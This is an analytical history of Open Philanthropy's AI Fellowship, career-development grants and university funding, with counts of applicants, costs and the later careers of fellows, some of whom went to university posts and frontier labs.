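# Open Philanthropy's fellowships, career grants and university funding as a route into AI lab safety research

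## The funder, the labs and the case for paying researchers early

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has spent money since the mid-2010s on getting more people to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has funded PhD students in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), people changing career, and university research groups. Some of these people later joined safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Such careers are fairly easy to list, but it is much harder to work out how many of them the money brought about, because the funder looked for people who were already very good.

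### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), with Tuna and Moskovitz still its main donors. On 18 November 2025, after nearly all the events in this history, the organisation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and put the couple's giving through it at over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Staff explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that the name changed because the organisation now advises many donors.

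Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how their money and working time can do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the movement itself among the causes that Tuna and Moskovitz have supported. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 essay that made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy, co-founder Holden Karnofsky observed that most of the few organisations then working on AI risk had links to effective altruism. He counted this as an advantage because it gave his staff good contacts, but he also worried about an "echo chamber". These ties also make it harder to judge what the funding achieved, because a student who won an award from Open Philanthropy may also have read the movement's books, attended its conferences and taken its careers advice, some of which Open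 Philanthropy also paid for.

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI dates from about 2015. The earliest grant in the list attached to its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* went that year to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Open Philanthropy's staff also wrote a short review of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The two scientific advisers who helped them were Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and now the chief executive of Anthropic.

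Spending rose quickly after that. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported about $40 million in AI grants for 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. So before Open Philanthropy paid its first AI Fellow, it was already a large backer of one of the labs that would later hire Fellows.

### Safety work inside the labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A lab safety team is a group inside a frontier lab whose main work is alignment, interpretability, safety evaluation or the study of harms.

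Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers or users intend. One difficulty is stating a goal. *AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's page describing its award for PhD students, gives the example of a system that aims only to maximise the money in a bank account and might commit crimes to do it. Another difficulty is that a system that behaves well on its training data may fail on unfamiliar inputs, or on inputs an attacker has designed to fool it. Interpretability researchers try to understand a trained model by examining its internal workings. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, ideally before release.

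In 2017, for example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train a system on human judgement. The system produces behaviours, a person rates them, and the ratings guide what the system learns next, so nobody has to write the goal down in full. Daniel Dewey, then the programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, discussed the work in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He thought the direction very promising and was encouraged to see two possible competitors working on it together.

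In 2018 those two companies offered most of these jobs, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. A reasonable guess is that there were a few dozen posts in total.

Olson (2026) estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to a summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. The count has no definition of "safety", which at these companies can cover policy work and policing users as well as research, so the number of research posts is probably lower.

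Even so, the number of jobs has very likely grown several times over. A student who started a PhD in 2018 and finished in 2023 entered a much bigger job market than existed when the award was made. Some of the movement into lab safety teams must therefore be due to the labs hiring more people, regardless of who paid for the degree.

### Why pay people early?

Open Philanthropy's case began with a shortage of researchers. In the 2015 review, it wrote that the problem received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of it from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations in the area, each ran on about $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy listed several questions for further study, including whether a philanthropist could help the field develop by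 supporting PhD students, postdoctoral researchers or fellowships.

The review also contains some contrary evidence. When the Future of Life Institute invited research proposals with $10 million from Elon Musk, it received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Plenty of academics seem to have been willing to take money for work on the subject, which raises the question of whether the field was short of people or only of funds.

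Karnofsky thought the underlying problem was what academic careers reward. He wrote in 2016 that researchers in AI and machine learning had little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to engage with these risks. He and his colleagues had by then spoken to 25 researchers outside their own circle, looking especially for sceptics. Most of the 25 broadly supported the plans but had not spent much time on the questions. This fits his explanation better than it fits a simple lack of funds, although a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of strong scepticism had declined to talk.

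His remedy included "pipeline building" through fellowships and similar programmes, which would produce more people who knew both the technical field and its risks. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. If that was right, there was time to train people, but not much. He also argued that a larger field would be worth having even if the research Open Philanthropy funded produced nothing useful.

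The other argument for funding researchers early was that it would make safety research more respectable. In August 2016 the funder gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety research within machine learning and lead more researchers to work on the topic.

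A year later, Dewey explained why both kinds of support seemed necessary. A research field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. So far the money had reached students through their professors. Dewey now planned to offer a fellowship directly to students, who could explore more widely because they were early in their careers.

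A PhD takes about five years, which is slow preparation if advanced AI might arrive soon. Dewey argued that funding PhD students was still among the best available approaches, because machine learning students already had most of the necessary skills and could start on safety problems at once. His argument is persuasive for students who were already well into a degree, but weaker for those just starting.

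Jobs at AI companies hardly figure in any of this, and Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to build an academic field. But it drew up its list of promising topics for fellows with advisers who included researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. A student who followed that list would have been learning to do work that people at the labs already valued.

Karnofsky conceded that Open Philanthropy's efforts could prove unnecessary if well-funded labs and interested academics ended up doing all the important research themselves.

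### Three kinds of funding

The money for people took three main forms.

| Funding | Dates | Recipients | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fellowship | 2018–2022 | 40 or 41 PhD students in AI and machine learning | $8.7–9.0 million |
| Career development grants | From 2018 | Individuals, for study, an internship or a change of career | About $159,000 in 2018, for two students; much more later |
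| University grants | From 2016 | Universities, research centres and professors | About $17.5 million to the Berkeley centre alone |

The fellowship total is the sum of the amounts that Open Philanthropy listed for its five classes. The range comes from the 2021 class, for which Open Philanthropy reported four fellows and about $1 million, while Good Ventures reported five and about $1.3 million. The first class had seven fellows and the second had eight (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2019). Open Philanthropy added ten fellows in 2020 and a last class of eleven in 2022.

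The second row starts with two scholarships that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2018 to "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", a forerunner of the broader programme. The figure in the third row covers only Berkeley. It combines the first grant there with a 2021 renewal of $11,955,246, which Open Philanthropy intended partly for training students.

The fellowship is the best known of the three. Its five classes together cost less than a third of the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

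### What an extra award can change

A PhD student in machine learning at a strong American university normally pays no tuition and receives a modest stipend. The money often comes from the adviser's research grants, and the student works on the projects those grants cover. Alternatively, the department pays the student to teach, or the student has a fellowship from the university, a government agency, a company or a charity. A fellowship usually belongs to the student and leaves more freedom over what to study.

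Dewey described the first arrangement from the funder's side, saying that an academic grant often pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. Russell's funding in 2016 is an example. Besides the new centre's money, Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. All of it supported his and his students' research.

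A student with a PhD place at Stanford or Berkeley would usually be funded even without an outside award, and the AI Fellowship was open to students who already had funding. An award could still free a student from teaching or from an adviser's project unrelated to safety, and introduce them to others with the same concerns. It could also make money available in the adviser's budget for another student, who might work on any topic. Someone who wants to leave a job to study has no such stipend, so a career development grant may determine whether they can make the change.

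The counterfactual effect of the funding is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. A selection effect is a good outcome that comes from choosing people who would have done well anyway. Suppose a music school auditions a hundred children and gives free lessons to the best ten, and five years later seven of the ten play in the city's youth orchestra. These were the strongest players to begin with, so perhaps six of the seven would have got in with whatever other teaching they could find. In that case the counterfactual effect of the lessons is one extra player, and the other six are a selection effect. Nobody can observe how many would have got in without the free lessons, and the nearest substitute is to follow the children who only just failed the audition.

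A strong selection effect is likely among the AI Fellows. Open Philanthropy chose the seven students in the first class from more than 180 applicants (under 4%), using criteria that included academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in the long-term effects of AI (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). A lab safety team would look for much the same qualities. One of the seven, Chris Maddison, was already a research scientist at DeepMind.

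## How the AI Fellowship chose and paid PhD students

Open Philanthropy ran the AI Fellowship as a yearly competition. Students usually applied in late October and heard the outcome the following spring. Dewey handled the first two classes alone, and Catherine Olsson, a colleague on Open Philanthropy's small technical AI team, worked with him on the third.

### Who could apply

Full-time PhD students in any country could apply with any research topic in AI, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students who had been admitted to a PhD program but had not started could also apply. Michael Janner, in the first class, was still finishing his bachelor's degree at MIT when he won.

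For the last round, Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted the call to a mailing list for women in machine learning on 15 October 2021. Applicants had two weeks to apply, and their referees had another week to send letters. Open Philanthropy also welcomed students who already had funding, as long as the programme's mission and community appealed to them. This is unusual for a scholarship, as a funder trying to keep students from dropping out for lack of money would put those without funding first.

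Some fellows had other support. Lydia Liu, in the 2019 class, had won a Microsoft fellowship, and Clare Lyle, in the 2020 class, was studying at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. According to the published biographies, 27 of the 41 named fellows were at three universities: 12 at Berkeley, 11 at Stanford and four at MIT. Few of them are likely to have needed the award to do a PhD.

### What Open Philanthropy looked for

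Open Philanthropy listed the same four criteria for every class. It looked for students who did excellent academic work, knew the technical side of the field well, reasoned carefully, and wanted to centre their research on how AI could affect the world on a large scale and over the long run. It did not explain in its announcements how it weighed the four criteria.

The fellowship's effect depends on whether it went mainly to students who already cared about AI risk or to the strongest students in the hope that they would come to care. The first class looks more like the latter. None of its seven biographies mentions the long-term effects of AI. They describe work on poker, language, robots that learn safely, image recognition systems and statistical tools, among other things. But each biography is only a paragraph long, and the students may have written much more about their motives in their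 applications.

Seven of the 25 fellows in the first three classes had spent time at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI before they won the fellowship. Jon Gauthier had been at both Google Brain and OpenAI, where his advisers included Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Open Philanthropy chose Alex Tamkin, Dami Choi, Ethan Perez and Stanislav Fort in 2020, and all four had already spent time at Google. If a fellow with that background later took a job at a frontier lab, it would be weak evidence that the fellowship had helped them get the job.

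### What fellows received

Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs, and payment of their tuition and fees. Both amounts stayed the same in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 calls, but the length of the award changed. In 2019, support ended with the fifth year of the PhD, so a student who won before starting could receive five years of support, while one at the end of the second year could receive about three. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal. The change made the award worth more to people late in their degrees, such as Adam Gleave, who was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class.

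The table gives the size and cost of each class. The last two columns use Open Philanthropy's current figures, and the averages are calculated by simple division.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | Under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | Under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | Under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
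| 2021 | 397 | 5 named | 1.3% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 (for four) |
| 2022 | No figure published | 11 | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | Over 1,130 in the first four rounds | 41 named | Under 2.7% in the first four rounds | $8,710,000 | About $215,000 |

All the amounts are estimates, because tuition and exchange rates can change over five years. Open Philanthropy first estimated that the 2018 class would cost $1,135,000, and later raised that estimate by $110,000.

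The averages also give a rough idea of how far along the fellows were in their degrees. The stipend and research money come to $250,000 over five years, before tuition. If the 2018 class had the same terms as later ones, its average of $178,000 would pay for three and a half years at most. Open Philanthropy was therefore often funding people partway through a degree, the group to whom Dewey's argument about speed applies best.

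The two totals for 2021 differ because Open Philanthropy cut the award from $1.3 million for five students, the figure Good Ventures published, to $1.0 million for four. Open Philanthropy's page on the award still has five biographies: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. The $300,000 difference is about what one fellow would cost over five years, so perhaps one of the five turned the award down or gave it up early, but Open Philanthropy has not explained the change. With four fellows, the acceptance rate for that year falls from 1.3% to 1.0%.

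Applications more than doubled between the 2019 and 2020 classes, while the number of places rose only from eight to ten. By 2021, about one applicant in 80 succeeded. Such strong competition makes a strong selection effect more likely. More than 1,100 applications failed in the first four rounds, so there are plenty of near-miss applicants (people who scored just below the winners) to compare with the fellows.

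### The broad mandate

Fellows did not have to work on safety. Open Philanthropy gave them what it called a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of AI research would be most valuable, discuss this with other students and professors, and then do whatever they thought most likely to make AI turn out well.

On a page of example topics, Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to propose others and warned that its reading list leaned towards papers by people its staff had talked to. The examples centred on alignment. Many were about reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a goal written out in full. Most of the others were about interpretability or reliability on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Open Philanthropy also listed research groups working on alignment, including Anthropic and teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, which gave applicants new to the subject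 the names of several possible employers.

The early classes reflected this freedom and included fellows whose projects were not safety research as the topics page described it. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was looking for ways to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Cody Coleman, a 2020 fellow, worked on making state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. But the same classes also included Smitha Milli, who wanted to make machine learning systems "more value-aligned", and Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of how well a model's behaviour matches human values.

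Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community. For each of the first four classes, it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet one another and other researchers with similar interests. It didn't mention gatherings in the 2022 announcement, though it still spoke of fostering a community. It is hard to tell from the outside how many gatherings took place or whether they changed anyone's research. Chris Maddison, a fellow in the first class, was a supervisor of Dami Choi by the time she won a fellowship in 2020, which is a small sign of a network.

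### What does the money buy?

An anonymous poster on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, asked why funders did not offer more PhD scholarships in AI safety, given that they already paid for other early-career safety researchers, and cited the AI Fellowship as one of the existing schemes. Olsson, replying as catherio, objected that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers" (*All of catherio's Comments + Replies*). The poster answered that the reason for funding them must then be quite different, and set the fellowship aside.

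The poster and a commenter then disagreed about what a PhD award can change. The poster mainly argued that students who bring their own money can bargain for the best supervisor at the best university and then choose what to study. The commenter doubted this, especially for the United States, where they thought good candidates rarely go without funding. They also thought that even a student with an outside award usually needs to work on something the supervisor finds exciting, or the supervisor will give less help. On this view, funding a PhD student who already has a place does little to direct research.

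The poster replied that funders could choose students whose supervisors already cared about safety, and that a keen student is one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic. Both replies have some merit, but the first weakens the argument that fellowships free students to work on safety, because a student with a sympathetic supervisor could probably have done so anyway.

The sceptical commenter suggested that the fellowship might mostly be a way to buy prestige for safety as a subject. That would explain the early choices. If some of the world's best machine learning students accept an award from a funder known for worrying about AI, other researchers may take those worries more seriously, whatever the students work on. Universities did treat the award as an honour. *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, from the University of Oxford's engineering department,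 announced that she was one of "just seven researchers worldwide" to be chosen. But universities publicise all sorts of prizes, and such an announcement doesn't show that AI researchers changed their minds.

The same commenter acknowledged that extra money might help students by giving them more time. They could, for instance, live closer to work or pay someone else to do chores.

Olsson did not give Open Philanthropy's full case. In a later exchange, catherio described the fellowship as a community rather than a set of separate scholarships, and said it would take years to build. The person she was answering replied that the community's value could still depend on how relevant its members' research was.

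Her account fits the rules better than the argument about freedom does. A funder that mainly wanted to free students from their supervisors' projects would have had little reason to welcome people with their own fellowships, but one that wanted to bring the right people together would not mind who else was paying them. Freedom may still have mattered a good deal to some students, especially those whose stipends came from a supervisor's grant for unrelated work. Finding out how often it did would require comparing what fellows worked on before and after the award with what applicants who narrowly missed out worked on over the same years, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published such a comparison.

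### The turn towards alignment in 2022

Fellows' biographies describe alignment research more often in the last class, that of 2022, than in the first four. Only three of the 30 biographies from the first four classes, those of Milli, Hendrycks and Burns, describe the person's work as aligning AI with human values or wishes, or use a close equivalent. Seven of the eleven biographies that Open Philanthropy published for the 2022 class use some form of the word "align" for the fellow's own research. Lauro Langosco named AI alignment as his primary research interest, and Erik Jenner wanted techniques that "could scale to arbitrarily powerful future AI systems".

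Counting uses of the word "alignment" is a crude method, since the word was becoming more fashionable and can mean several things. In Qian Huang's case it meant matching machine reasoning to human reasoning. The count also misses Gleave, who studied how systems learn human values and how opponents can make them fail, and Johannes Treutlein, who wanted to keep AI systems safe as they become more capable. Including these two, nine of the eleven were working on alignment or something close to it. The other two were Daniel Kunin, who used ideas from physics to explain how neural networks learn, and Maksym Andriushchenko, whose work on resisting hostile inputs would fit under reliability on the topics page.

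Several of these students had started working on alignment before they won the fellowship. Jenner, Langosco and Cynthia Chen had all worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start in 2016, and Cassidy Laidlaw was a student of its founder, Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy was now choosing from a field it had helped to create, which makes it harder to say what the fellowship added. Its money may have helped students who came through the centre a good deal, but through the university grant rather than the fellowship.

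Part of the shift came from a second funder. Five of the eleven, Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin, also held Vitalik Buterin fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which carry the name of a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The two funders split the cost of these five equally. (Open Philanthropy called them postdoctoral fellowships, apparently by mistake, because all five were PhD students or about to become one.)

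The two awards were easy to combine because they paid almost the same amount. The Future of Life Institute offers tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. It also reimburses shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. The main difference is that the institute funds only research on existential safety, which broadly means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, while Open Philanthropy let fellows choose their topic.

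But the joint awards do not account for the whole change. Without those five, three of the remaining six biographies use the word, compared with three of 30 in the earlier classes.

The awards shared with the Future of Life Institute explain why the 2022 class looks so cheap. If every fellow cost the same in total, and the $1,840,000 covers only Open Philanthropy's half of the shared awards, the full cost was about $216,000 per fellow, close to the programme's average. The institute would then have added around $540,000. It had selected the five students with shared awards itself, so it might well have paid for them in full had Open Philanthropy not existed. In that case, Open Philanthropy's half left the institute with more money for other people.

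The Future of Life Institute has put its own fellowship programme on hold while it reconsiders its direction. It is taking no applications in autumn 2026, and its *Fellowships* page has no date for a return. The last deadline for PhD students was in November 2025.

### How the programme ended

The last known call for applications to Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship went out in October 2021, and the last awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants shows none after that class. The organisation does not appear to have announced the programme's closure or publicly given a reason for it.

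The best evidence about the cause comes from Ajeya Cotra, who took over the technical AI safety grants after a period without a clear leader. Cotra (2023) writes in *New roles on my team* that by 2020 or 2021 the team had grown to three people under Nick Beckstead, plus half of Bergal's time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead then left for other roles in 2021. For a while, Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, including the PhD fellowship. Bergal then moved full-time to capacity building, the funder's name for work that brings people into a field or helps those already in it.

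Cotra began making grants in October 2022, but soon had to spend all her time on emergency grants after the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The fund had been a large donor to the same causes and depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By October 2023, when her first colleague joined, she had closed most of the old programmes and was designing new ones almost from scratch. A competition for PhD students needs open applications and contacts with academics who might take up safety research, but Cotra wrote that the team had been too short of time to invite the applications or build the contacts.

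Bergal described the same shortage in a forum comment at about that time. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for direct AI safety work and that many of its grantmakers, including her, had far too little time.

A shortage of staff is the most plausible explanation, since a lack of money is unlikely to have been the reason. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022, considerably more than in any of the previous several years. The fellowship had averaged about $1.7 million a class, or 7% of that. Staffing may not have been the only reason, though. Cotra also wrote that rapid progress in AI was changing which research projects were feasible, and most of her own grants had gone to groups founded since 2021 or to work that had only recently become possible. Those conditions would have made a five-year commitment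 to a student a less obvious choice than it was in 2018.

Students could still ask Open Philanthropy to pay for a PhD. Its *Career development and transition funding* describes one suitable applicant as a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to reduce the risks from advanced AI. That programme took the opposite approach from the fellowship to students who already had other funding. It also asked applicants for a commitment to reducing risk, which the fellowship had left to each student's judgement.

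Existing awards continued after the competition stopped. A student who began a PhD in 2022 could receive funding until 2027, and Laidlaw deferred his award until 2023, so some of the last class may not have reached the job market yet.

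## Where the AI Fellows went to work

None of the seven students in the AI Fellowship's first class appears to have joined a lab safety team. Four work at universities, two do other research at OpenAI, and one was at the engineering company Bosch in 2024. They won their awards in May 2018, so they have had time to finish their degrees and change jobs.

The table follows those seven, four of the eight fellows from 2019 and one of the ten from 2020.

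| Fellow | Class | First job after the PhD | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Member, Institute for Advanced Study | Assistant professor, Toronto |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch | The same (April 2024) |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | The same |
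| Michael Janner | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | The same (April 2025) |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Researcher, Meta | Research scientist, OpenAI |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Teaching faculty, Princeton | Lecturer, Princeton |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Stein Fellow, Stanford | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Postdoc, Prescient Design | Chief executive, Guide Labs |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Postdoc, Cornell | Assistant professor, Princeton |
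| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Postdoc, MIT | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | Technical staff, Transluce | The same |

The first jobs listed for Berkenkamp, Janner, Brown and Choi are the earliest in their public profiles, and they may have held short posts before those.

These 12 people are a poor sample of the 41 fellows. All but one come from the two earliest classes, whose biographies seldom mention alignment. The other 29 include Smitha Milli, Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and the whole 2022 class, whose work was much closer to that of a lab safety team when they won the fellowship. The share who have joined such teams is therefore very likely higher across the programme than among these 12. Even so, for a majority of the 41 to have joined, at least 21 of the other 29 would have had to.

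### How the rules change the count

In the counts below, a job is lab safety work only if it is on a safety team at a frontier lab, so interpretability research at a university counts as a university post. University posts also include postdoctoral jobs at universities and Maddison's year at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton. Jobs held during the PhD do not count as first jobs.

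| Destination | 2018 class, latest post | All 12, first job | All 12, latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety team | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other frontier lab research | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| University post | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety non-profit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Start-up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other company | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 12 | 12 |

The share of fellows in lab safety teams is zero under either rule, both for the 2018 class (0 of 7) and for all 12 fellows. It is still zero if past jobs count, based on the jobs these fellows list.

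The choice of counting rule matters much more for frontier lab research of any kind. In the 2018 class, only Janner took a first job at a frontier lab, which is 14% of the class. Brown has since moved to OpenAI, so the share by latest post is 29%. Counting any frontier lab job since the PhD adds Maddison and raises the share to 43%. The University of Toronto's undated staff biography, *Chris J. Maddison*, lists him as both an assistant professor and a research scientist at DeepMind. He no longer mentions DeepMind among his posts on his home page (Maddison, *Chris J. Maddison*), so he has probably left. Counting jobs before the award as well adds Gauthier and raises the share to 57%.

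More than half of the first class of AI Fellows have worked at a frontier lab, but only one in seven went straight to one after the PhD. Neither figure measures how many worked on safety.

Meta is a borderline case because it also trains large general models. Moving it into the frontier lab row would raise the number of first jobs there from one to two but not change the number of latest posts.

Counting the later classes would raise two further problems. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein were about to start their PhDs when they won the fellowship in 2022, and a five-year degree would keep them studying until 2027. Including current students in the denominator makes the share in lab safety teams look too low, while leaving them out gives more weight to people who finished quickly. Some students also leave a PhD early to join a company, so the first job after leaving the programme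 would be a better measure than the first job after completing the PhD.

### Mostly professors

Seven of the 12 are at universities, including three at Carnegie Mellon and two at Princeton. Raghunathan finished at Stanford in 2021 and did a postdoc at Berkeley before going to Carnegie Mellon, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. She is one of 126 winners of a 2026 Sloan Research Fellowship, a prominent prize for early-career academics (*Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). Ilyas joined Stanford's statistics department in autumn 2024 (*A new Stein Fellow for 2024*, Stanford University, 2024) and has since become a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

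This is close to what Open Philanthropy originally wanted. Dewey argued in 2017 that a research field needs professors who can take on students, and five of these 12 fellows are now professors. Fong does research at Princeton as well as teaching introductory courses (Princeton University, *Ruth Fong*). Judging the fellowship only by how many people it sent to lab safety teams would give it no credit for any of them.

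But the academic route was slow. Liu won her award in 2019 and became an assistant professor in 2024, after a postdoc at Cornell (Princeton University, *Lydia Liu*). Simchowitz won his the same year, spent three years as a postdoc in an MIT robotics group and started at Carnegie Mellon in January 2025, according to his CV (Simchowitz, *Max Simchowitz*). A PhD student who joined either of them at the start will probably finish around 2030, about 11 years after the awards. Open Philanthropy thought in 2016 that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and the wait takes up a large part of that period.

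Maddison already lists six former PhD students on his home page. Two of them, Choi and Daniel Johnson, are at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems. The other four went to Huawei and to the AI companies Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines. There is little basis for crediting Maddison's own award with the two at Transluce, especially as Choi had a second supervisor, David Duvenaud, and an award of her own. Still, a professor can influence many careers, which a list of what each fellow did next leaves out.

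### Did their research change?

Several fellows work on safety-related problems outside the frontier labs. Adebayo spent 2022–2023 at Prescient Design, a machine learning group in the drug company Genentech, and then co-founded Guide Labs (Adebayo, *Julius Adebayo*). The company designs models that people can inspect and steer. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), he argues that researchers who analyse trained models have produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably control. Much interpretability research at the frontier labs takes this approach, so he had an intellectual reason to work elsewhere.

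Berkenkamp's research at Bosch includes safe exploration, which means keeping a learning system within set limits while it tries new actions (Berkenkamp, *Felix Berkenkamp*). Ilyas explains his interest in existential safety in a profile for the Future of Life Institute (Ilyas, *Andrew Ilyas*). He began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. He considers them a small version of the alignment problem, because the model interprets the data in a way that is valid but differs from how humans interpret it.

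Six of the 12 now do safety research, if that includes work on reliability, interpretability or safe learning: Raghunathan, Fong, Ilyas, Adebayo, Berkenkamp and Choi. Perhaps three of them (Choi, Ilyas and Adebayo) meet a stricter definition, which requires someone to work for a safety organisation or publicly connect their research with the risks of very advanced AI.

All six had related interests before they received any money. In 2018, Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning "provably reliable", Fong was trying to explain what happens inside neural networks, and Berkenkamp was working on robots that learn safely (Open Philanthropy). In 2019, Ilyas and Adebayo described reliable systems as their goal, and Adebayo had studied interpretability for a master's degree (Open Philanthropy). Choi wanted to make the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and more interpretable. None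 of the six is a clear case of someone who moved to safety from an unrelated topic, though the fellowship may have helped them keep going and may have changed how they thought about the long term.

Gauthier, if anything, moved away from AI risk. When he won the fellowship, he announced that he and Open Philanthropy would support work on more interpretable language systems and discuss the "short- and long-term potential risks" of AI. Since September 2023 he has been a postdoc in a San Francisco laboratory that studies language in the brain. That work follows naturally from his PhD in cognitive science and has little to do with AI risk.

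The two fellows at OpenAI also stayed near their earlier interests, and both do capabilities research. Janner describes his work as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and ChatGPT (*Michael Janner*). Brown first worked at Meta, where he helped create CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy at a human level (TEDAI, *Noam Brown*). At OpenAI he works on reasoning models, which use more computing time on a question before answering it. His Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) introduces the idea through the poker programs he worked on as a student, including one that lost to four professionals in 2015, three years before he became a fellow.

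### Lab ties that came before the award

Ten of the 41 fellows are known to have worked or trained at a large company's AI lab before they won.

| Fellow | Class | Earlier tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Research scientist at DeepMind |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Time at Google Brain and OpenAI |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Student researcher at Google Brain |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | One-year residency at Facebook AI Research |
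| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Residency at Google Brain |
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Time on Google's Brain and Language teams |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | One-year residency at Google |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Time at Facebook AI Research and Google |
| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | One-year residency at Google |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Research internship at Amazon AI |

Nine of the ten mention the tie in their award biographies. Adebayo does not, but other sources mention his residency. Other fellows may have left out similar jobs, so the number is probably higher than ten.

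Some of these ties were strong. Maddison was a founding member of AlphaGo, DeepMind's project to build a program to play the board game Go, and he spent two days a week at the company during his doctorate (Maddison, *Chris J. Maddison*, a student profile at Oxford). Gomez was still at Google Brain when he won the fellowship, and had earlier worked there with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One of Perez's two PhD supervisors, Douwe Kiela, worked at Facebook AI Research.

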